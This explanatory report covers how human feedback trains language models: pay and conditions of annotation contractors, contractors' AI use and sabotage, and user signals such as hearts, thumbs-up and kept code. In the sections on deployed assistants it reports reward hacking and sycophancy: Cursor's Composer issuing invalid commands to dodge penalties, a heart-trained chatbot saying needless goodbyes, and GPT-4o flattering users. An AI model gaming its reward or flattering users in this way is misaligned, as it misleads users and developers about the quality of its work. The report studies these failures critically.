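Annotation companies spread their work over thousands of people, many of whom need a second job. AI laboratories mostly don't hire these workers directly. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes how firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Outlier find professionals to train models for companies like OpenAI and Meta. Google's raters can be even further removed from the company. Its contractor GlobalLogic employs some workers itself and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity.

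Choosing the better of two answers is now only one of the jobs in paid annotation. For *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (The Verge and New York Magazine), Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 workers in the AI training supply chain. Some write rubrics, while others grade the rubrics, score a chatbot's answers against them, or write an ideal answer. Some have to invent requests that a model can't handle. Teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants role-play an office to produce a hundred or more files for an imaginary company, and another team then uses the files to make a model fail.

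### Pay by the hour and by the task

Most of the work that American contractors do on chatbots is no longer paid by the label. Nieman Lab reports that Outlier, a Scale AI subsidiary, pays by the hour for labelling data, drafting prompts and grading answers. Some lower-paid work, much of it in poorer countries, is still paid by the task. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP story published in Dawn, describes a Venezuelan woman in Colombia who earns 5 to 25 cents a task on five platforms. It also reports that Remotasks, another Scale AI subsidiary, pays about one cent for tasks that can take hours. Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates.

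A time limit can make hourly pay work much like pay by the task, because time spent being careful past the limit is unpaid. A worker at Telus, another of Google's contractors, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about video reviews with a five-minute limit, where someone who took ten minutes was still paid for five. At 14 dollars an hour, that review pays 1.17 dollars however long it takes, so a person who needs ten minutes makes 7 dollars an hour.

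Advertised rates vary widely. AITraining.jobs, a job board, reads the platforms' public listings every hour and publishes the median rate for each platform and field in *The AI Training Rate Card*. On 4 December 2026, 3,988 open roles stated an hourly rate. The table shows the highest and lowest platform medians in four fields, for roles in all locations.

| Field | Highest median | Lowest median |
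|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Part of each gap arises because platforms hire in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. Listings also don't show how many people a platform will hire or how many hours they will get.

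Workers can earn much less. The 160 workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey reported a median of 15 dollars an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. At the median pay and hours, three unpaid hours a week would lower effective pay to 13.60 dollars an hour, and eight would lower it to 11.80.

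Annotation work looks more comfortable at Mercor, but many of its contractors probably get few hours. The company says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* cites a Bloomberg report that Mercor pays contractors more than 2 million dollars a day. If both figures describe the same period, the average contractor gets around 470 dollars a week, or about ten hours' work at 45 dollars an hour.

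### Rushed tasks and unclear targets

The Alphabet Workers Union, a branch of the Communications Workers of America, carried out the survey with the advocacy group TechEquity between April and July 2025. They also interviewed 15 respondents. The respondents worked for 28 firms. Their tasks ranged from rating search results to writing prompts, so only some of them judged chatbot answers.

More than half of the respondents whose jobs set an average time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One former Outlier worker said they had five minutes to read an essay, grade it and write feedback. Raters for Google told the Guardian about similar time pressure, and its article, reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), reports that the time for a task was cut from 30 minutes to 15.

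Time pressure could affect which items get labeled and how good the labels are. More than 60% of workers in the union survey at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because they had too little time. If workers skip long conversations, the labels will over-represent short ones. Those who don't skip may judge the opening paragraphs and guess about the rest, in which case a response with a friendly explanation but a wrong spreadsheet formula has a good chance of being rated above a correct one.

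Only 14% of respondents found the standards for keeping their job completely clear. In the proofreading experiment, people who didn't know exactly how many mistakes they had to find did better than those who knew, so a little vagueness can be useful. However, the proofreaders knew what counted as a spelling mistake, while some of the data workers said they never learned why a task had been rejected, which gives them no way to improve.

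A former Outlier worker with business expertise described being marked down by a reviewer who had none. The worker said managers often preferred not to deal with the appeal and advised producing more good work to raise the average score. An expert in that position might reasonably start writing what a non-expert reviewer will accept.

The report's summary says that 87% of workers regularly get tasks they aren't adequately trained for. That figure seems to count everyone who didn't answer "never", including the 37% who said it happened sometimes. A fairer figure for "regularly" is the 46% who said it happened several times a week or more. The report also says that in late 2024 Google stopped encouraging raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge, and began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater without medical training could then give an answer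 about chest pain high marks for clarity and miss dangerous advice in it.

The survey collected workers' accounts and didn't test their labels. The union is campaigning for better conditions for these workers. It tested the questions on its own members, then distributed the survey through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to answer. A broader survey of more than 5,000 platform workers, described in WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, put 73% of them in a group that often does such work only temporarily or occasionally. Occasional workers have less reason to answer a union questionnaire or worry about a timer. On the other hand, confidentiality agreements and fear of dismissal may keep some unhappy workers from responding.

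### Mercor's contractors

Dzieza follows a writer, identified by the pseudonym Katya, who had lost work to AI. She enjoyed her first project for Mercor, which paid well and involved writing model answers and rubrics. It stopped after two days, and a supervisor later announced that it was cancelled. Her next project had so little work that people dropped what they were doing when tasks appeared and raced to finish as many as they could. A later project resembled the first but paid 8 dollars an hour less, and she had to complete harder tasks in the same time.

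Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose, time limits shrank and pay fell as projects went on. Business Insider reported that Mercor ended a project called Musen, which had employed more than 5,000 people at its peak, and then offered contractors similar work on a project called Nova for $16 an hour, $5 less than Musen had paid. A Mercor spokesperson called the information "inaccurate".

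Sudden cancellations weaken one of a contractor's main reasons to be careful, the hope of more work. In the earlier example, care had to raise the chance of a follow-on contract by ten percentage points to be worthwhile. If there is a 50% chance that the follow-on project will never start, care has to raise the contractor's chance of being selected for it by 20 points. The contractor may do better to spend the time applying to another platform.

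Unpredictable work also means some people start their tasks tired. When one group of contractors learned at 7pm that tasks were coming, a worker asked how long the tasks would last. Another wrote, "I'd like to know whether I can sleep or not." When no answer came, they swapped tips for staying awake.

Mercor tracks contractors' time with Insightful, a program that records what they do on their computers. It can classify time as unproductive, which may then be deducted from their pay, and it prompts people who haven't typed for several minutes to say whether they have been working. The companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating. But careful judgement involves a lot of reading, which a program that monitors typing can easily confuse with idleness.

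Chris, a television writer, began switching the timer off while he read instructions, and kept working unpaid when he exceeded the time limit. His labels may have been as careful as ever, but underreporting hours can still harm the project. If a task takes five hours and contractors record three and a half, a manager who looks at the records will see no reason to extend the limit and may shorten it.

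Contractors usually know the laboratory only as "the client" and must guess what their work is for. On one project, Katya judged conversations in which users in Malaysia and Vietnam seemed to be practising English. A good answer would correct their mistakes if the chatbot was meant to be a language tutor, but constant corrections would be annoying if it was meant to be a companion. A contractor who guesses wrong could label every conversation carefully and still teach the model the wrong thing. The secrecy does have one advantage for the laboratory, since it is harder for contractors to steer a model towards a cause when they don't know whose model it is.

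### Rating ChatGPT conversations

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a rating project for OpenAI, based on leaked documents and an interview with someone who works on the prompts. Hundreds of contractors read real conversations between ChatGPT and its users. For each task, a contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several answers. Under the instructions, answers should be helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm". Contractors also train the chatbot to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human.

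Requiring annotators to write a summary and a critique makes it harder for them to rate answers without reading them, but it doesn't give them information that only the user has. A contractor who sees a shopkeeper's request for a formula might not know that the shopkeeper's spreadsheet already records refunds as negative numbers, and could sincerely prefer the wrong answer.

OpenAI's published response to Cox concerns privacy. The company said that contractors don't see usernames and that it filters conversations to remove personal information before contractors see them, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

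A week later, Cox (2026) reported on a wider set of OpenAI projects in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. According to an internal document, these projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. Three contractors told him that the rules forbid reviewers to use AI, and two said people had lost their jobs for using it. One admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had needed "a little boost" and that the work brought no joy.

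Some contractors review other people's work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, too many dashes or very fast completion. Their instructions describe AI detection software as unreliable and forbid its use. Reviewers must instead judge the overall pattern, and they must not tell the person what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. This may catch some cheats, but on a project with tight time limits, an honest contractor who works fast enough to keep the job may also look more like a chatbot.

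Mercor, which had hired two of the three contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said it invests heavily in detection and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them. Neither Mercor's statement nor the contractors' accounts give the share of labels that come from AI.

### How common AI use is

The best-known estimate of AI use by crowdworkers is from 2023, when researchers including Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL asked 44 workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise texts. Equity Mates' *The People Paid to Train AI Are Outsourcing Their Work to AI* reports that the researchers estimated AI had done 33% to 46% of the work. The range comes from applying two thresholds to a very small sample. According to *Some Crowdworkers Are Using ChatGPT to Generate Data*, a classifier rated 15 of the 46 summaries as at least 98% likely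 to be ChatGPT's work and 21 as at least 50% likely.

The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Summarising is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so workers had more reason to use one than if they were only choosing between two answers. But rating jobs now often require written explanations too, and chatbots have become far better at writing them. Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for people who label preferences for current models.

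The recent evidence is anecdotal. A retail expert told Dzieza that the limit for each of her tasks fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Her job was to write requests that a model would fail to answer. She turned off the monitoring software, asked two chatbots how to change her request so that they would fail, and had another chatbot make the text sound more human. In an unattributed article excerpt that Infrapink posted on a forum, a former Outlier worker describes using AI against the rules and then being promoted to a job that included catching others who did the same. He checked screenshots that a program took of workers' desktops at random intervals.

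Andrew Lauzon, who rated answers for Google through GlobalLogic, said in an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that managers told raters to ask Google's own model, Gemini, when they didn't know something, instead of spending an hour on research. If Gemini gets a fact wrong, a rater who relies on it will approve the same mistake in the answer.

AI use also distorts ratings on matters of taste. Random clicking shrinks the gap a reward model learns between two answers, but annotators who rely on a chatbot that consistently picks the same answer can widen it. Suppose 73% of careful people prefer the rhyming goldfish poem, and a third of annotators hand the choice to a chatbot that always picks it. The poem's share rises to 82%, and a reward model would score the two poems 1.5 points apart instead of one.

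### A stake against the learner

Paid annotators may also have a reason to want the system to fail. In the union survey, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. A video editor who rates clips for Mercor told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Futurism, that she jokes with friends about training AI to take her job someday. In the payoff equation, an annotator who is training their own replacement has a negative s, because a better model makes them worse off. Extra care is worthwhile for them only if it earns enough to cover both the effort and the damage to their own prospects.

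At least one contractor claims to act on such hostility, though apparently not from fear of replacement. The contractor, who has trained models for several AI companies, told Cox that they either choose answers at random or choose the worst one to sabotage the training. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others rate the same kind of material. This is the most direct report of strategic feedback from a paid annotator of language models, but it comes from one anonymous person.

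If one annotator in ten picks the goldfish poem they like less, the rhyming poem's share falls from 73% to 68.4%, twice the drop that coin-flipping would cause. Golden questions should catch a consistent saboteur quickly, because they will get the obvious pairs wrong.

Sabotage would make no financial sense for most annotators. Suppose 10,000 people label data for a model that threatens their jobs, and the model would arrive a year later if all of them sabotaged it. One person's share of that delay is about 53 minutes. For someone who earns $90,000 a year, that share is worth $9, which hardly justifies risking the contract.

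The incentive is stronger in small expert projects. If only 20 screenwriters train a model to write scripts, by the same calculation each gets a delay worth 4,500 dollars. It may also take another screenwriter to notice that a scene is subtly bad. Many experts still do the work because they need the money, and some enjoy it or take pride in it. Fear of replacement may be more likely to make them think less carefully at the end of a long day than to make them plan sabotage.

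Nobody seems to have tested whether annotators who expect AI to replace them produce worse labels. A data firm could ask about this in a staff survey and compare the answers with annotators' scores on golden questions, which have known correct answers, but contractors who fear for their jobs would have good reason not to answer the survey honestly.

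## Feedback from users of deployed assistants

Most users, unlike a contractor training their own replacement, want an assistant to work, because its answers affect them. They are the largest group with a stake in those answers, and they give feedback for free. But developers rarely see a user's considered judgement. Most often they get no feedback at all, and otherwise they usually see only a thumbs-up, a heart or a follow-up message.

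If the shopkeeper gives a thumbs-up to the friendly answer with the wrong formula, the rating may be sincere, but it reflects how the answer looked before the accountant found the £300 error.

### Training a chatbot on hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response and choose a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on these hearts. The researchers wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and linked to longer-term satisfaction. To check the link, they looked at which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day.

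A rise of ten percentage points in the rate at which a user gave hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. Similar rises in thumbs-up and thumbs-down were associated with 5% higher and 7% lower odds, respectively. These differences are small. If half of users would stay anyway, 8% higher odds means that about 52% stay. People who already enjoy chatbots may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back, so the link doesn't show that earning hearts makes users stay.

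Users give a heart to about one response in 1,000. Han and colleagues built a training set of a million responses, 10% of which had a heart. Each response came with up to ten of the conversation turns before it. They trained a reward model to predict the probability that a response would get a heart, and used that probability as the response's score.

Hearts come one at a time from unrelated conversations, unlike preference labels, which compare two answers. To see how much this matters, the researchers took an existing preference dataset and kept only one answer from each pair. A reward model trained on this data was only 3% less accurate at ranking answers. But the original annotators had seen both answers before choosing, while a user who gives a heart has usually seen only one.

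The training set also counts every response without a heart as a negative example, including those that delighted someone who never uses the button.

The reward model scored a response with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising the type of conversation, since hearts are concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and emotional bonding with the chatbot. A second test avoided this problem by using the same 10,000 prompts for ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Each version's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change it had produced in how often real users gave hearts. The reward model was therefore very good at predicting hearts, though these tests don't measure how useful hearts are as feedback.

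The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot with reinforcement learning. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness and 0.3 to safety, both scored by reward models trained on annotators' labels, and differed only in the weight they gave to hearts. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Heart rate, compared with no weight | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
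|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million responses. The 9.7% gain is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because Han and colleagues assigned users to versions at random but calculated the p-value as if every prompt were independent. A few users who leave many hearts could produce a difference of that size.

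Both versions trained on hearts were more cheerful, and the rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The version that gave hearts more weight also started saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes in every message. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and responses containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average response to have one. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts.

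The reward model also gave low scores to some proper refusals and was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. It would be unreliable for choosing between the shopkeeper's two formulas, since the wrong one has the friendlier explanation.

### Four biases in users' ratings

Meta also runs AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of the characters' underlying model in *CharacterFlywheel*. They tried five user signals: hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user replied within ten minutes. They concluded that reward models trained on such signals were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning because of four biases that a chatbot can exploit.

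- Users often give no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and save it for the final concrete answer. The reward model therefore learns to prefer long answers to questions. A chatbot that asked the shopkeeper whether refunds were already negative numbers would avoid the £300 error, but the question would probably earn nothing.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. The reward model learns to favour flattery.
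- Approval rates differ between types of request. Suppose 90% of ratings for generated images are positive, but only 40% of those for romantic role-play. A reward model could predict most ratings correctly by recognising the type of request, without learning anything about quality.
- Ratings reflect earlier turns. A user who is pleased with three good answers may give a thumbs-up to a poor fourth one.

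Users don't have to misreport anything for these biases to arise. Every one of the ratings could be sincere.

Nie and colleagues also cite the failure of their twelfth version. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time. This win rate had usually been between 50% and 65% for successful versions. A second reward model, trained on internal test conversations, gave the twelfth version a win rate of only 43.7%. In the live test, the number of people using the characters hardly changed, and active users' engagement with them fell by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that they had optimized too heavily for an unreliable score, and now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

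This failure is weaker evidence against user ratings than it first appears. The project's main reward came from trained annotators who compared responses, many of them in real users' conversations. The twelfth version therefore seems to have exploited flaws in a model of annotators' judgements, which could happen with any reward model.

The team kept two of the user signals, the predicted chances of a reply and of a thumbs-up, for choosing training examples. In this method, known as rejection sampling, chat models write several responses to a real user's message, reward models rank them, and the best one joins the training set if its score is high enough. Because the scores only select from responses that the models already write, there is less room to exploit them than in reinforcement learning.

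Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. But engagement was the project's goal, so this doesn't show that chatting more made people better off.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and gave its account of what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

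The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. It also says ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats can make flattery worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison with the same update without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

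User feedback misled OpenAI again when it was deciding whether to release the update. The small group of users who tried the update in a live test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but flattery wasn't on their list of things to check, and the company had no separate launch test for it. OpenAI went with the users' feedback and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

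In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It still considers ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### Code that users keep or undo

Programmers have to work with the code they accept from an assistant, so what they do with it may be better evidence than a heart. The code editor Cursor has trained on this evidence directly. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which they accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

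$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing it therefore increases the expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Unlike Meta's use of hearts, this rule doesn't count silence as a failure, so the model can learn when to leave people alone.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. A programmer who used to accept 30 suggestions out of 100 would now accept about 30 out of 79, which means roughly as many useful suggestions with fewer interruptions.

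A programmer may press Tab to accept code and then delete it a minute later, though. Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on later evidence, including whether an edit stays in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply. It can use these responses to produce a new version of the model every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that in a live test edits persisted 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

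Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Meta's thumbs-up data had the opposite bias and discouraged clarifying questions, and neither signal measured whether a question was worth asking.

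Microsoft uses feedback from GitHub Copilot users more cautiously. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), an AI model grades the suggestions during training, and users' behaviour helps Microsoft decide which version to release. Microsoft counts how many suggestions people accept, dismiss or ignore, and how many accepted characters remain after 30 seconds and after 5 minutes. It doesn't rely on any single measure because, for example, showing more suggestions can increase both acceptances and interruptions.

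These counts depend on the editor as well as the model. When Microsoft stopped suggestions from reappearing after users had ignored them, dismissals fell by 22.4%, although the model hadn't changed. As with GPT-4o, employees noticed a problem that was missing from the users' data. Those who tried an early version found that it sometimes inserted code in the wrong place, a fault that hadn't shown up in the benchmarks or the live experiments.

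Programmers' written replies can be more informative than whether they press a key. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team studied conversations in which senior engineers at the company used a coding assistant for their daily work. An AI judge classified 76.6% of the engineers' replies as neutral, 20.0% as negative and 3.5% as positive. The engineers complained almost six times as often as they approved, whereas the people who taught the simulated kitchen robot gave mostly praise. When the assistant did well, the engineers usually just moved on to the next request.

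The judge recorded what the engineer had expressed and, separately, whether it was fair. If the assistant followed an instruction exactly and the engineer then rejected the result, the reply counted as negative but unfair. The Qwen Team decided not to train a reward model on the replies, because it expected a stronger assistant to exploit the gap between a fixed score and what people want. Instead, the team trained the assistant directly to make approved work more likely and rejected work less likely. Compared with ordinary training on the same conversations, this raised the share of tasks solved from 54.2% to 59.8% on a public benchmark and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal one.

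That is the best evidence so far that the reactions of people who need the work done can improve an assistant's accuracy and not just its tone. But the engineers were experts as well as users, and the study did not compare their feedback with labels from paid annotators. An AI judge also had to interpret every reply, so its mistakes could distort the assistant's training much as a reward model's would.

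Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents for *SWE-chat*. Users interrupted the agent or objected to its work after half of their prompts. Although keeping code doesn't prove that it works, 59% of the code that agents wrote survived into a commit (a saved version of the project), and 65% did in sessions where the agent wrote practically everything.

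Baumann and colleagues point out that users may have kept more code in those sessions because they checked less, not because the code was better. An automatic scanner found that those sessions introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code themselves. Part of that difference could come from the kinds of project that people hand over to an agent completely. Even so, a developer who rewarded an agent for every line that users kept would be rewarding some security holes that nobody had noticed.

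### Satisfied now or right later

A user has a stake in feeling satisfied now and in being right later. The shopkeeper's immediate satisfaction depends on the explanation, while being right matters for the tax return. If the shopkeeper tests the formula against the till roll before rating it, the rating can reflect both stakes, whereas a rating given on sight reflects only immediate satisfaction.

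Users may give high ratings to conversations that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three had a higher rate of thumbs-up than the rest.

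Some people regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would have recorded the opposite judgement.

Asking users again after a month would catch some of these cases, but not all. Sharma and colleagues also found people who had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, and who had cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships as a result. Most still believed the theories and expressed no regret. They would presumably have given the same high rating a month later, so a developer would need evidence besides the user's opinion. The researchers could only detect regret that people expressed in the same conversation, so they couldn't determine how common either outcome is.

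Waiting also makes feedback harder to use. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether a user stays, are much harder to predict from a response. If someone reads 200 responses in a month and then leaves, the developer can't tell which one made them leave. If a programmer undoes an edit after five minutes, the developer knows which edit was rejected, but the programmer won't have discovered a security hole by then.

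Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect some of this to change as agents take on longer tasks, because users will respond less often but will judge finished work instead of single edits. That should bring the two stakes closer when users can test the result, as with a program that either runs or crashes. It helps less with a legal letter, which may look finished for years before anyone relies on it.

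### Who responds

When users give a heart to about one response in 1,000, a small group can supply a large share of the hearts. Suppose 1% of users give a heart to one response in 20, and everyone else to one in 2,000. If they all use the chatbot equally, the overall rate is about one in 1,000 and the 1% supply about half of the hearts, so their taste would influence the reward model's positive examples as much as everyone else's combined.

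People may also be more likely to leave feedback on some answers than on others. Suppose 100 shopkeepers get the friendly wrong formula. Twenty test it, find the mistake and leave no heart. The other 80 are pleased, and 5% of them leave a heart, for a total of four. Another 100 shopkeepers get the short correct formula, which works but has no charm, and 2% of them leave a heart, for a total of two. A reward model trained on hearts would learn to prefer the wrong formula.

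Thumbs-down ratings would help here if the 20 disappointed shopkeepers used them. But some would fix the formula themselves instead, and others would switch to another assistant, whose developer would never learn why they had switched.

The studies of coding users have their own selection problems. The developers in Baumann and colleagues' study had agreed to publish their sessions, and the engineers in the Qwen Team's study all worked for one company. Both groups probably check code more carefully than beginners, who may accept whatever runs. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned an extra test phase for users who volunteer to give feedback. These volunteers may look harder for faults than a random sample of users would, but they may also like ChatGPT more.

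Growth in the user base can also change what feedback means. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't tell whether the cause was a change in Claude's behaviour, in users' trust in it or in the kind of people who leave ratings.

### What paid annotators can correct

Paid annotators can judge every response in a random sample, so developers don't have to rely on the users who choose to give feedback. Annotators can also give more specific information than a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues regularly asked theirs whether a response was an unnecessary refusal or a repetitive stock phrase. At Meta AI, a score based on annotators' labels showed the drop in helpfulness while the number of hearts was still rising.

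Instructions to annotators can also counter a known bias. Contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily, for instance, train ChatGPT to flatter users less. Users can't be expected to mark down a compliment they enjoyed, but an annotator might, because the compliment isn't meant for them and they have a rule against flattery.

Annotators share other biases with users. They also see an answer before anyone has acted on it, and under a tight time limit they may be no better than the shopkeeper at spotting the wrong formula.

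Sharma and colleagues found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred responses with a higher risk of distorting users' beliefs or decisions. Removing thumbs-up ratings from training therefore wouldn't be enough to solve the problem. The finding doesn't show that paid annotators caused this preference, since the labels used to train such a model can come from several sources.

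Annotators also have to guess what users will like. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge which of two responses was more engaging. The team's best reward models matched a randomly chosen annotator only about 60% of the time, compared with over 70% on pairs where all three annotators agreed. Users' own behaviour may be a better guide to what they enjoy.

A developer could use users' complaints and undone edits to find where an assistant may be failing, then pay experts by the hour so that they have time to check whether it was. The experts would also need to check a random sample of answers that earned a thumbs-up, because a user may not yet know that an answer was wrong, such as a shopkeeper whose accountant hasn't yet pointed out the error.

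## How labelling errors reach the trained model

A shopkeeper swayed by a friendly explanation and a contractor who clicks without reading can both choose the wrong formula. More labels will average out the contractor's random clicks, but a shared preference for friendly explanations pushes the model in the same direction every time, much as deliberate manipulation does.

### Random and shared errors

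Suppose careful people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time. The table shows how labels chosen by coin flip change A's share of the labels and the resulting Bradley-Terry score gap.

| Share of coin flips | Labels for A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.20 |
| A fifth | 82% | 1.52 |
| Half | 70% | 0.85 |

When some labels are chosen at random, the preferred answer's lead shrinks but it stays ahead. To identify the preferred answer in a close pair equally reliably, a company needs about 1.6 times as many labels if a fifth are random and about four times as many if half are.

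Suppose careful annotators prefer the shorter of two answers 55% of the time, but a fifth of all annotators always choose the longer one. The shorter answer then gets only 44% of the labels (0.8 × 0.55), so the reward model scores it 0.24 points below the longer one instead of 0.20 points above. Collecting more labels makes this mistake more certain, because the shorter answer has about a one-in-ten chance of getting a majority of 100 labels but almost no chance with 1,000. If that fifth chose at random instead, the shorter answer would still lead with 54% of the labels.

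In this example, annotators who follow a lazy rule or sincerely like long explanations have the same effect on the model as annotators who deliberately try to steer it. A stake in the learner might therefore stop random clicking without changing the tastes that annotators share.

Annotators' shared habits matter most in close comparisons. If just over 9% of annotators always choose the longer answer, they reverse a 55 to 45 preference for the shorter one, but reversing a 90 to 10 preference takes more than 44%. The reward model may then favour length everywhere, scoring long answers about medicine too highly because annotators liked long poems. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning amplifies such errors, since it trains the chatbot to produce whatever scores well.

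### Experiments with random errors

Most experiments add errors by swapping the winner and the loser in a random share of pairs. A coin flip is right half the time, so swapping 20% of labels has the same average effect as replacing 40% of them with coin flips. This corresponds to an effort level of 0.6. Swapping 40% corresponds to 0.2, and swapping 50% leaves nothing to learn.

In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) swapped labels in two public datasets, one of chatbot conversations and one of summaries. To test a reward model, they had a chatbot write 20 answers, let the reward model pick one, and asked GPT-5 whether that answer was better than the chatbot's ordinary one. They also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the labelled pairs without a reward model. The table gives win rates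 in conversation for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. A rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Training method | No labels swapped | 20% swapped | 40% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ordinary | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Reward model, noise-tolerant | 81.4% | 78.9% | 72.6% |
| DPO, ordinary | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| DPO, noise-tolerant | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |

The ordinary reward model lost under two points when the first 20% of labels were swapped, and almost nine more when the next 20% were. Swapping labels did more damage with an even smaller model, Qwen-3-1.7B. With 40% of labels swapped, its reward model's picks won only 43.9% of the time, so choosing at random would probably have been better. The original labels also contain some errors, so the first column doesn't show what perfect labels would achieve.

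In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) found a similar pattern with T5-Large, a much older model. They treated a larger model's scores as the truth, so they knew the correct label for every pair. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, adding ten percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly with 45% of labels wrong, but made the model worse at 50%.

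Arithmetic explains some of this acceleration. Swapping the first 10% of labels removes a fifth of the difference between the labels and coin flips, while increasing the swapped share from 40% to 50% removes all of the difference that remains.

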